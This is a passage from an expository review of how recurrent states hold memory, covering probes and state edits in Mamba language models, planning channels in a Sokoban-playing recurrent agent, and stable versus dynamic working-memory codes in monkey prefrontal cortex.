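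In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct a text from the final snapshot of Mamba's complete state, which includes a short buffer of recent inputs. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap with the original text was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of four tokens (words or fragments of words) and 66.6 for texts of 256 tokens. Numerals fared worst, with about half of them missing from the reconstructions of the longest texts. Hossain and colleagues link this to how rarely each numeral occurs in the training data. However, the second network is itself a language model, so it can guess many ordinary words from their neighbours but has little chance of guessing "57". Some of the gap between numerals and other words may therefore reflect what the network can guess rather than what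 the state has kept.

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, were more pessimistic about the same small model. They found that the final states of unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A probe trained on these states to judge whether a sentence was grammatical gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences, 322 of which belonged to the other class. But a large component shared by every sentence would produce the same similarity, and subtracting one average state from another removes that component. The remaining differences may be tiny but still reliable. Wagh and Singh also averaged the state over one of its two dimensions, which could cancel information. Their results suggest that some information survived, since a probe on the same averaged states classified sentence sentiment with 79% accuracy, though in a single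 run.

Following the state through a sentence shows more than a single snapshot does. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) translated Mamba's recurrent state at each word into the vocabulary items it was most likely to promote later. They did the same for the residual stream, the vector that passes up through the layers for the current word and does not itself carry over to the next. One prompt asked which country borders the US state where the Space Needle is. At one layer of Mamba-2, "Seattle" ranked first in the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, although the prompt never names the city. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer they examined while the model was reading "its northern border", then returned at the end. A snapshot of the residual stream in the middle of the question would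 have suggested that the model no longer held the city's name.

The state is not always more informative. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never entered the state's top 100, but the model correctly answered 5.

Wang and Reid also changed the states to test whether the models used these concepts. In Mamba-3, editing the state and the residual stream together put a chosen word among the five most likely next words in 677 of 728 trials. On questions that required the model to reason from the substituted concept, the same combined edit produced no right answers in 90 trials, while editing the state alone produced 16. That is a better result than it seems, because the unedited model answered only 27 of the 90 original questions correctly.

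## Planned moves in a Sokoban-playing network

The agreement studies sorted snapshots by whether a noun the network had already read was singular or plural. Researchers can also sort snapshots by what happens later in the episode. If an agent's state at move 5 depends on whether it will push a box left or up at move 20, the state may contain part of a plan. Researchers have looked for such plans in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, first with probes and then by reading individual dimensions.

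### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The usual training levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019 under the name DRC, for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". It learns from reward alone, without a simulator for trying out moves. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state has the same layout as the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The network updates each square from that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board, so a channel is one kind of unit repeated on every square. The version that both groups studied has three layers, so its state on an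 8-by-8 board contains 12,288 numbers (3 layers × 32 channels × 64 squares, for both h and c).

Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. Each run is called a tick, and the top layer's output at one tick feeds the bottom layer at the next. The network chooses an action only after the third tick. A snapshot must therefore be identified by both move and tick. The board stays the same during the three ticks, so any change in the hidden state between ticks comes from the network's own computation.

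The Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every move, so it could in principle work out its plan from scratch each time, unlike the agent in the corridor example, which had to remember a light that had gone out. Finding a plan in the hidden state is therefore not enough to show that the network carried it over from an earlier move.

### Probing for the next push

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict two things about every square of the board: which side the agent will next enter it from, and which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". They recorded the cell state after the third tick of each move. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held at the square in question, so it had 160 weights (32 for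 each answer). They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

Accuracy would have been a poor measure here, because most squares see no further action. Judging from the published error rates, "never" is correct for about 80% of squares on the first question and 90% on the second. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "left" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "left" squares that it finds):

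F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers. A probe that always predicts "never" scores just under 0.2 on either question. The table gives the averages of the published scores for each answer.

| What the probe reads at the square | Agent's next entry | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Cell state, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
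| Cell state, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Cell state, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The baseline in the first row is easy to beat because that probe's only input is what the square holds, such as a wall or a box. When Bush and colleagues also gave the probes the surrounding 3-by-3 block, the baseline rose to 0.46 for the agent and 0.52 for the boxes, while the probes on the cell state gained less than 0.1. This small gain suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square instead of spreading it over the neighbours.

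Even the larger baseline is a linear probe that sees only a small part of the board. Comparing the network with it shows that the network has computed something such a probe can't read off the board, but the network might have computed it since the last move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet, which has no recurrent state, so a plan can exist without any memory from earlier moves.

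### Plans that take shape between ticks

Holding the agent still gives better evidence that the state carries something forward. Bush and colleagues blocked all movement for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks with an unchanging board. They applied their probes at every tick and compared the predictions with what the agent did once it was free to move. The probes' F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. The network received the same board throughout, so the improvement must have come from the state it passed from one tick to the next.

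The probes were trained only on snapshots from the third tick of each step. Lower scores at the first two ticks could therefore mean either that the plan was less complete or that the network encoded it differently. Comparing scores only at ticks 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, the third tick of each step, avoids this ambiguity.

The extra steps also changed how the agent played. In one set of levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels. In decoded plans from the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grew backwards from the far end, and the planned first push changed once the path reached the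 mouth. The path takes more ticks to extend along a longer corridor because each layer passes information mainly between neighbouring squares.

Some agents create extra steps for themselves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five moves. Holding it still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. When they replaced each circle with a forced pause of the same number of steps, the agent followed the same path as it had after circling for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.

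These circles are useful for comparing snapshots because the board is identical before and after one, so any difference between the states comes from memory. They also make it risky to align episodes by move number, since an agent that has circled for six moves is at a different stage of its solution from one that set off at once. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded the first five moves of every episode from their probes' training data because the plan was still forming. They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently circling. Its F1 score was only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a constant answer, so there is little sign that the network records the circling itself.

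### Steering the agent with a probe

To test whether the agent used what the probes had found, Bush and colleagues edited the cell state. A linear probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, which can also serve as a direction in the state. If g is the cell state at a square and w is the list of weights for "left", the edit is

g_new = g + w

Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which a box could travel to its target by a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent chose the short option. They added the weights for "never" along the short option at every move, and the weights for the required direction on the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long option. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random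 weights of similar size.

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better on average, but random weights succeeded surprisingly often. For the agent's path, success rates varied widely across the five sets of random weights, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points in every layer. Some random edits evidently disturbed the short path enough to send the agent the other way. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits, success fell for both kinds of level, and much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The high figures in the first row therefore depend substantially on closing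 off the short path.

A further test used 200 corridor levels like those above, none of which the agent could solve without extra steps. Success meant playing *better* than usual, which an edit is unlikely to achieve merely by damaging the network. Editing layer 2 to direct the agent into the corridor worked very well, but editing it to direct the first box out of the way worked no better than using random weights, even though the probes had predicted box pushes best in that layer, with an F1 score of 0.93. Editing the box's direction was much more effective in layer 3, where the score was lower. The layer where probes predict a move best is thus not always the best one to edit to change the agent's behaviour.

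### Channels that carry the plan

A probe with 32 weights per answer may combine many channels or rely on one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network from the 2024 study one channel at a time. The gates give single units a reasonable chance of having their own meaning, as in an ordinary LSTM.

They found channels that are strongly active on exactly the squares from which the agent will later push a box in a particular direction, and others that do the same for the agent's own steps. They called these *path channels* and sorted all 96 hidden-state channels by inspection.

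| Group | Content | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Future pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Future steps in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future movement in several directions | 29 |
| Next action | The coming move only | 8 |
| Entities | Mostly the positions of targets | 8 |
| Unlabelled | No pattern recognised | 21 |

The first three rows cover the 59 path channels, and the remaining rows cover the 37 others. Some channels signal a future push with negative values, and many are offset from the board by one square, so the entry for one square describes its neighbour. Taufeeque and colleagues found each offset by shifting the channel up to two squares in every direction and keeping the shift that best matched the board and the agent's later moves.

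To test what these channels remember, the researchers used a well-targeted ablation. At each move, they set the chosen channels' stored values to zero and recomputed them from the previous observation alone. This kept whatever the network could compute from a single observation but removed anything carried over from earlier moves, a distinction the probes could not make.

Removing the memory from all 59 path channels in this way lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues also tested 37 of them chosen at random, and the rate fell by 41.3%, about four times the drop for the other channels. The agent still solved some levels with no memory in any path channel, presumably because it could rebuild part of the plan from the board before each move.

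The network also seems to carry its plan mainly in the hidden state h, whereas the language model's number units store their contents in the cell state c. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the first tick of every move, the rate of solved levels fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent could not solve any levels. Bush and colleagues had probed the cell state of a separately trained DRC network. Since c and h looked very similar in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, Bush and colleagues' probes may have read a near copy of the hidden state, if the two networks work alike.

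### Channels compared with probes

The 2024 study had already tried to control this network through probes. Adding a fixed multiple of a probe's weights made the agent choose random actions, so Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that raised the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h_new = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / (p·p)

Here p is the list of the probe's weights, and h·p is the probe's score before the edit. If the score is already high enough, the edit changes nothing. For each move, the researchers tried to induce each direction the agent would not have taken, and counted a success if any attempt worked. They used this generous rule because the agent resists moves that would obviously ruin the puzzle.

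The 2025 study followed the same approach on 10,000 moves, but set the labelled channels directly.

| What was edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, two types | 99.7% and 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes identify what predicts the plan, not what causes the agent's behaviour, because probes give weight to channels that merely accompany the path channels. The gap of more than 30 points for agent movement supports this conclusion, but the gap for box movement is under four points and the margins of error overlap (±2.1 and ±2.5). The highest scores come from channels just before the output, which contain only the next move and so provide no evidence about longer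 plans.

Under this scoring rule, an edit could succeed simply by disrupting the network. An edit that made the network choose among the four actions at random would hit at least one of three intended actions 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), which is higher than the score for the agent-movement channels. In practice, disruption seems to produce much lower scores, since edits along the 2024 study's probes for the next box and the next target succeeded only 15% and 13% of the time under the generous rule. A direct control, such as equally large changes to unlabelled channels, would still be useful. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score for the agent-movement channels to their lack of influence on moves in which the agent pushes a box.

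Because the researchers knew what each channel meant, they could also write a plan into the state by hand. In one level, a box could reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with both paths drawn except for two squares each. The network completed both, and the agent then took the longer one. When the longer path lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the agent took the shorter. The network seems to favor a path it can complete quickly, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one. This result is more specific than a changed next move, but it comes from a single level.

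### Two pushes from one square

A plan can use the same square twice. For example, the agent may push one box right from a square and, some moves later, push another box down from it. The short-term channels, which predict movement up to about 10 moves ahead, can't hold both pushes at once because channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square. The network also has long-term channels, which take no part in this inhibition and predict movement from about 10 moves ahead to the end of the episode.

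Taufeeque and colleagues collected cases of this kind and aligned them at the first push. The long-term "down" channel was active well before that push, while the short-term "down" channel became active only after it. They traced this handover through the gates of one short-term "down" channel, including its j gate, which acts like the input gate in an ordinary LSTM. Before the first push, the short-term "right" channel keeps this j gate nearly closed, so little of the signal from the long-term "down" channel gets through. Once the agent has pushed the first box, the new positions on the board cancel the completed push in the "right" channel. The j gate then opens, and the short-term "down" channel becomes active for the second push.

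What a researcher would learn from two snapshots, one taken before the first push and one after it, depends on the conditions as well as the time. The table shows the difference at the shared square for two comparisons, assuming the channels behave exactly as described and an active channel has a positive value.

| Channel | Right then down, minus right only: before | The same: after | Right then down, minus down then right: before | The same: after |
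|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term right | none | none | positive | negative |
| Short-term down | none | positive | negative | positive |
| Long-term right | none | none | negative | negative, fading |
| Long-term down | positive | positive, fading | positive | positive, fading |

In the first comparison, both conditions have the same first push, but only one has a second. The early snapshot shows that the network stores the second push in the long-term "down" channel. In the late snapshot, the push is also stored in the short-term "down" channel, which soon becomes the stronger of the two. A researcher with only one of these snapshots would pick the wrong channel for the other time.

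The second comparison reverses the order of the pushes, so all four channels already differ before the first push. After that push, the short-term channels' differences change sign. A probe that relied on them would then be wrong almost every time, like the probes on the language model's short-range units after a second noun. Pooling the two snapshots would largely cancel the short-term differences, and only the long-term channels would seem to matter.

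The short-term channels still represent the next push from the square, but that push is now a different one. The probes that Bush and colleagues used would have missed the second push in the early snapshot, because their label for each square was the direction of the *next* push. The label was "right" until the agent had made that push, even though the state already contained "down". To find the later push, a researcher would have to train a second probe on the direction of the push after next.

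Perfectly matched episodes are difficult to obtain for these comparisons. A level in which a second box needs to cross the square normally has a different layout from one in which it doesn't, and the agent can see the layout, so an intervention would be useful here too. Taufeeque and colleagues base their account of the handover on the signals that reach the gates. One could erase the long-term "down" channel at the shared square just before the first push and measure how quickly the short-term channel becomes active. If it becomes active just as fast, the network can reconstruct the second push from the board and does not need the stored copy.

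Plans also disappear from the channels when the planned path runs into a wall. Obstacles produce negative values in the channels, and the same weights that extend a path one square at a time spread these values back along it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on cases from 512 levels where activity at a planned square had more than halved in one step and an adjacent square had a negative value. Making the negative value positive kept the planned square active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also come from competition between directions. A snapshot taken before a plan disappears in this way would show a path that the agent never follows, which may account for some of the probes' early errors.

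### Other networks and unlabelled channels

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on four more DRC networks trained from different random starting weights. They labelled channels automatically instead of inspecting every one again. For each channel, they tried different displacements and both signs, and labelled it if it predicted one kind of future movement with an AUC above 0.95. This method found 28 to 36 planning channels in the new networks, compared with 38 in the original. Each new network had between two and five long-term channels. The automatic labels are approximate, since on the original network they matched the manual box and agent labels with an F1 score of only 0.74.

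The weights that extend a path forwards and backwards appeared in all the networks. Most also had the pattern of weights through which different directions inhibit one another. The study reports no ablations or interventions on the four new networks, so the evidence that an agent *depends* on its path channels still comes from one trained network.

The role of the 21 unlabelled channels in that network is also unclear. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, but they also used regression to predict every channel's values from the visible board and the agent's future moves. For the unlabelled channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.40 with the actual values, compared with 0.16 when the regression used the board alone. For the combined path channels, the figures were 0.48 and 0.23. The unlabelled channels may therefore hold parts of the plan in a form that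 nobody recognised by eye. The ablation of the 37 non-path channels includes no separate result for these 21.

Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. It sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the account of the channels doesn't cover what triggers the switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent's starting position by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

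### A partner's destination

A 2026 blog post by an individual researcher, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, applied the probing method to two agents that use a modified DRC network with the same weights. The agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and have to reach goals at the top through a left, centre or right corridor. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's, and both are penalised if they collide in a corridor.

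The researcher trained a separate probe at each time-step to predict the partner's corridor from an agent's cell state. The macro F1 score was 0.344 at step 0, close to the one in three expected from guessing, and 0.903 by step 5. The cell state clearly contained the information by then, but the observation might have too, because after five moves on such a small grid the partner may already be in its corridor or standing in front of it. The post reports no baseline probe on the observation like the one Bush and colleagues used, so the rise could reflect either the partner's visible position or an inference about where it was heading.

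The intervention was much less successful than those in Sokoban. The researcher added the probe's weights for one corridor to the cell state during an episode, and the agent's longer-term behaviour did not change. Its probabilities for the next action shifted slightly, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Any change in the probabilities gives a positive divergence, so the result is informative only when compared with the effect of a random edit. The edit for the right-hand corridor had 1.35 times the effect of a random one, and the edits for the other two corridors had no more effect than a random one.

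The researcher thinks the policy probably reads the partner's goal from directions other than the one the probe found. Two features of the task could also explain the result. First, the agent can see its partner at the next step, and the new observation may overwrite a false belief. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, repeated their "never" edits at every move. Second, the agent has its own goal, so it would have no reason to change its route unless the two were about to collide. A fairer test would insert the false destination just before the agent and its partner enter the same corridor and measure whether the agent waits.

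The researcher also points out that the shared weights are a confound. Both agents turn a goal into movement in the same way, so a probe might pick up features the network uses for its own navigation instead of an inference it makes from watching the partner. The researcher proposes training the two agents with separate weights in future experiments.

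## Memory codes that change during a delay

In the Sokoban network, a planned push moves from one channel to another while the agent is still playing. Neuroscientists have long debated whether memories in the prefrontal cortex change in a similar way, using tasks in which a monkey has little to do for a second or two except remember. A memory might stay in one pattern of activity, pass through several, or sometimes leave the neurons' activity altogether. A snapshot at a fixed moment would look different in each case.

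### The delayed-response task

In a delayed-response task, an animal sees a cue, waits after it disappears, and then makes a response that depends on it. In a common version for monkeys, the animal looks at the centre of a screen while a cue briefly marks one of several positions around it. After a delay, the monkey moves its eyes to the remembered position at a go signal. The screen looks the same during the delay whatever the cue was, so differences in activity between cues cannot come from what is on the screen. They can come from preparation for the eye movement, because the monkey already knows where it will have to look.

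*‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* (Stokes, 2015) describes early recordings in which some prefrontal cells raised their firing rate during the delay, kept it raised for as long as the monkey had to remember, and returned to baseline after the response. Their firing depended on the remembered position, and in other tasks some cells kept their selectivity even after distracting items appeared. These cells seemed to hold the memory, so researchers looked for units that keep firing.

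Attractor models explained how a cell could keep firing after the cue ends. Neurons with similar preferences excite one another, which sustains the activity the cue started. The network settles at a fixed point, with a different one for each position, and returns to it after a small disturbance. Such a memory is also easy to use because another brain area could read it with the same weights at any time.

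Only a minority of cells stay selective throughout a delay; most are selective briefly, at different moments. Stokes also notes that when every delay has the same length, strong activity sometimes appears only towards the end, as if the monkey were preparing to respond.

### Stable and dynamic codes in monkeys

The cross-time test can distinguish three possibilities. Neither a fixed point nor a steadily rotating memory would produce the pattern in the last row of the table.

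| Code | Trained and tested at the same moment | Trained at the cue, tested late in the delay | Trained and tested at two different moments late in the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable throughout | high | high | high |
| Dynamic throughout | high | near chance | near chance |
| Dynamic, then stable | high | near chance | high |

Real recordings do not always fit one row. In *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features* (2017), Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo showed two monkeys a patch of dots moving in one of four directions. In some trials the dots vanished after a second, and in others they stayed on the screen. After another 1.2 to 2 seconds, two test patches appeared in succession, and the monkey released a button to report which one matched the first patch's direction. Because the response did not depend on that direction, the monkeys could not turn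 the memory into a planned movement during the delay.

The researchers trained probes on the activity of 272 neurons in successive 40-millisecond windows. From 240 milliseconds after the dots appeared until the end of the delay, probes transferred between nearly all pairs of windows with above-chance accuracy. But when the monkeys had to remember the direction, only 33% of the test windows, or about 370 milliseconds, had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of probes trained and tested in the same window. When the dots stayed in view, 70% of the windows did, or 780 milliseconds.

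So the directions that carried the memory only partly overlapped over time. The difference between the percentages matters more than their exact values, because with more trials a smaller loss would become significant and both percentages would fall. The second case may also be stable because a constant stimulus on the screen keeps driving the same cells.

Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo pooled neurons from 64 sessions, about four per session, into one population, so their data were not true snapshots. Pooling preserves each neuron's average response but loses the way neurons vary together within a trial. Researchers who study artificial networks can avoid this problem by recording every unit at once.

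### Slow cells and a reversed code

Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, asked whether some cells are better suited to stable memory than others. They recorded 694 neurons in four prefrontal regions of two monkeys. A cue showed one of 24 positions for half a second, followed by a one-second delay. A second cue then showed how large the reward would be, and after another one-second delay the monkey made its eye movement. In other trials the reward cue came first. The reward cue mattered to the monkey but gave no information about where to look, so it was a good test of whether a memory survives an interruption.

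They measured how slowly each neuron's activity changed at rest, in the second before the first cue. If R is the correlation between a neuron's spike counts at two moments, it usually falls as the lag between them grows:

R(lag) = A e^(−lag/τ) + B

The time constant τ is large for a neuron whose activity drifts slowly. The formula fitted 358 of the 694 neurons.

Only the ventrolateral region, with 139 recorded neurons, kept the position through the delays. When Cavanagh and colleagues split its neurons at the median τ, both halves encoded the position equally well while the cue was showing. During the delay, the slow half kept the information and settled into a stable code, while the fast half lost most of it and held the rest in a dynamic code. Each half had at most 70 neurons, so the split is fairly coarse. Slowness at rest is not enough for a region to keep the position through a delay.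 The anterior cingulate cortex had the slowest neurons of the four regions but encoded position only briefly, around the time of the reward.

The stable code in the slow half differed from the code in the cue period. A probe trained during the cue tended to make the opposite prediction during the delay. Cavanagh and colleagues found this reversal only after subtracting each neuron's average activity over all positions. Before the subtraction, the activity patterns in the two periods were positively correlated.

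An example with two invented neurons shows how both results can be true. For "left", they fire at 22 and 4 spikes per second during the cue and at 18 and 6 during the delay. For "right", they fire at 18 and 6 during the cue and at 22 and 4 during the delay. The two "left" patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.99, because the first neuron always fires more than the second. But the mean-difference vector reverses. The averages over both positions are 20 and 5 in each period, and subtracting them from the "left" patterns leaves (2, −1) during the cue and (−2, 1) during the delay.

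The reward cue then disrupted the stable code. Information about position became much weaker, and probes trained on the first delay did not transfer reliably to the second. Of the neurons that encoded position during the first cue, fewer than 18% encoded position alone by the end of the second delay, and many had begun to encode the reward. Yet the analysis included only trials in which the monkey later looked at the right place.

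The order of the cues also affected the memory code. By the second delay, a monkey had received the same information in either order and had to prepare the same eye movement, but a probe trained on one order could not read the position from the other during that delay. Probes transferred best between the two orders when Cavanagh and colleagues aligned the trials by the onset of the position cue, so aligning them by elapsed time in the trial would have concealed a similarity.

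Persistent activity is supported by the stable period in the first delay, which appeared in just the cells the theory would predict, and by the above-chance transfer in the motion task. But the cue-period code did not last, and behaviour remained correct after the stable code had broken down. That should not happen if a classical attractor held the only copy of the position. Another region may have held a copy, though, and Cavanagh and colleagues found a weak remaining signal in the ventrolateral cells. Their results are stronger evidence against an undisturbed fixed point in this population than against persistent activity in the brain as a whole.

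Averaging across trials complicates the argument further, because a neuron that fires in short bursts at different moments on different trials will seem to fire steadily in the average.

Whether a code is stable or dynamic may also depend on the type of cell. Ceccarelli, Ferrucci and colleagues (2023), in *Static and dynamic coding in distinct cell types during associative learning*, sorted 1,457 prefrontal neurons by the shape of their electrical spikes. Probable pyramidal cells, which send signals to other areas, had a stable code, while probable interneurons, which act locally, had a dynamic one that became more stable once the monkeys had learned which response went with which stimulus. But they analysed the first second after the stimulus appeared, so the finding is more about encoding a stimulus than remembering it across an empty delay.

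### Loading a memory efficiently

Why would a network put a memory into one pattern only to move it to another? Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, argue that this can be the most efficient way to load it. Two units are enough to follow the argument. In this invented network, the updates after the cue are

h₁(t) = h₁(t−1) + h₂(t−1)

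h₂(t) = 0.5 h₂(t−1)

At each step, unit 1 keeps its value and adds the value of unit 2, while unit 2 loses half its value. Only unit 1 can hold a lasting memory, so the persistent direction is (1, 0).

Suppose the cue can set the starting state to any vector of length 1, with the sign reversed for the opposite cue. Loading the memory into unit 1 gives the state (1, 0), which doesn't change. Loading it into unit 2 gives (0, 1), and unit 1 then receives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. The indirect route therefore produces a memory twice as large from a cue of the same strength.

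Starting with a mixture of both units can leave a slightly larger value in unit 1 than starting with unit 2 alone. A starting state (x, y) leaves x + 2y in unit 1, and among vectors of length 1 this is largest for about (0.45, 0.89), where it equals √5, or about 2.24.

| Starting state | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Late in the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
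| (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.25) | (1.75, 0.13) | (2, 0) |
| (0.45, 0.89) | (1.34, 0.45) | (1.79, 0.22) | (2.01, 0.11) | (2.24, 0) |

A larger final value makes noise less likely to push the state to the wrong side of zero. Alternatively, the network can reach the same final value with a weaker response to the cue.

As the route through unit 2 gets stronger, the angle between the best starting state and the persistent direction grows. If unit 2 contributes a total of g times its starting value, the best starting state is proportional to (1, g), so the angle is 63 degrees for g = 2 and 84 degrees for g = 10. Stroud and colleagues call the best starting direction the most amplifying mode. In random networks of 1,000 neurons, which contain many such indirect routes, this mode was nearly orthogonal to the persistent direction.

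This advantage requires asymmetric connections. In a symmetric network, where the connection from one unit to another is as strong as the connection back, the decaying directions are at right angles to the persistent one and add nothing to it, so the best direction for loading the memory is the persistent one. Many classical attractor models had symmetric connections, which may be why they predicted a stable code from the start.

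The indirect route also takes time, because unit 1 is at zero when the network starts at (0, 1). A network that has to respond immediately should load the persistent direction instead.

Recording the two-unit network at the cue, with the start (0, 1), would show the whole difference in unit 2 and none in unit 1. Ablating unit 2 then would destroy the memory, which would seem to confirm that unit 2 was the memory unit. Late in the delay, the same ablation would have no effect on the memory. Unlike in the rotating example, the difference here eventually stops moving, so a snapshot late in the delay would show which unit holds the memory, but not how the memory got there.

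Stroud and colleagues also tested the idea in nonlinear networks of 50 units that had to remember one of six cues. They optimised the starting activity for each cue and then restricted it. Networks with unrestricted connections remembered less well at the end of the delay when the starting activity was forced to lie within the directions of the later memory, but not when it was forced to be orthogonal to them. In symmetric networks the results were reversed. Controlling the starting state in this way directly tests how it affects memory, which recordings alone cannot do.

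The monkey data covered 438 prefrontal neurons from one animal and 625 from another, recorded during the eye-movement task. Probes trained and tested at the same moment were nearly perfect throughout the cue and delay. A probe trained late in the delay was near chance when tested on the cue, and it improved over the first second of the delay. The recordings resemble the last row of the table above, where the code is dynamic and then stable.

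That pattern alone does not show efficient loading. In a large population, a randomly chosen direction is also almost orthogonal to the later memory, so a network that loaded its memory at random would produce a similar matrix. To distinguish efficient from random loading, Stroud and colleagues fitted a 20-dimensional linear model to the first second after cue onset and measured how much of the variance between cues lay in the quarter of directions that the model amplified most, and how much lay in the quarter that persisted longest. At first the overlap was high with the amplifying directions and at chance with the persistent ones, whereas random loading would start at chance for both. Later the overlap with the amplifying directions fell and the overlap with the persistent ones rose.

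The crossover is good evidence against random loading, although it depends on a model fitted to averaged trials, and nobody stimulated the neurons along the supposed amplifying directions. The account also doesn't explain the reversal that Cavanagh and colleagues found. In a linear network with one persistent direction, the best starting state always has some positive overlap with the later memory, as (0.45, 0.89) has with (1, 0). A probe should therefore transfer weakly or at chance, not give the opposite answer. Nonlinear networks can begin with a negative overlap, but Stroud and colleagues' example is not statistically significant.

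### How training shapes the code

The networks described so far used optimised starting states. Stroud and colleagues next trained all the weights of 50-unit networks, including the cue weights, and varied only the period in which the networks had to give the right answer.

| When the answer had to be right | Resulting code |
|---|---|
| From cue onset through the delay | Stable |
| Only after the go signal | Mostly dynamic |
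| From shortly before the go signal | Dynamic, then stable |

The third requirement matched the monkey data best, including the crossover between amplifying and persistent directions. Stroud and colleagues justify this requirement by the flexible role of prefrontal cortex, but they tried several, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. Anyone planning a snapshot can still use the comparison, because the training objective gives some idea of whether to expect a stable code.

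Miconi's networks fit this pattern. They received a single reward at the end of each trial, based on their output over the last 200 milliseconds, so training did not directly reward holding the first stimulus in a fixed form. Their code for it was dynamic, as the first section described. Leftover activity in individual units could not have carried the memory across the 200-millisecond gap, because each unit's activity had a time constant of only 30 milliseconds. Training may not fully explain the dynamic code, however, because Miconi started from networks close to chaos, which produce rich, changing activity even before training.

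A network's state can change during a delay while its code for the remembered information stays the same. Bi and Zhou (2020), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, discuss a task in which monkeys compared two vibrations separated by a fixed delay. The monkeys did not need to time the delay, yet elapsed time accounted for more than 75% of the variance in their prefrontal activity. Bi and Zhou trained networks of 256 units on tasks that combined timing with remembering a position or making a decision. The networks encoded elapsed time in directions orthogonal to those encoding the other information, so the paths for different positions ran roughly parallel.

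If the hidden states in two conditions move in parallel, the difference between them is the same vector at every time-step. For example, if the state is (1, t) in one condition and (−1, t) in the other, the difference is always (2, 0). A plot of the states would show constant movement, but a probe trained to identify the condition at one time-step would work perfectly at all the others.

Fast units can also produce slow memory. In *Protocol for analyzing slow cortical dynamics in mouse neuronal recordings*, Shymkiv and Yuste (2026) apply the same analyses to recordings from mouse auditory cortex and to artificial networks of 25 to 50 units. They run same-time and cross-time probes, and they also compare how long the whole population stays away from its baseline with the timescale of individual neurons. If neurons are briefly active one after another, the population can stay away from baseline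 much longer than any single neuron stays active. The resting time constants that Cavanagh and colleagues used would miss such a sequence because they describe one neuron at a time.

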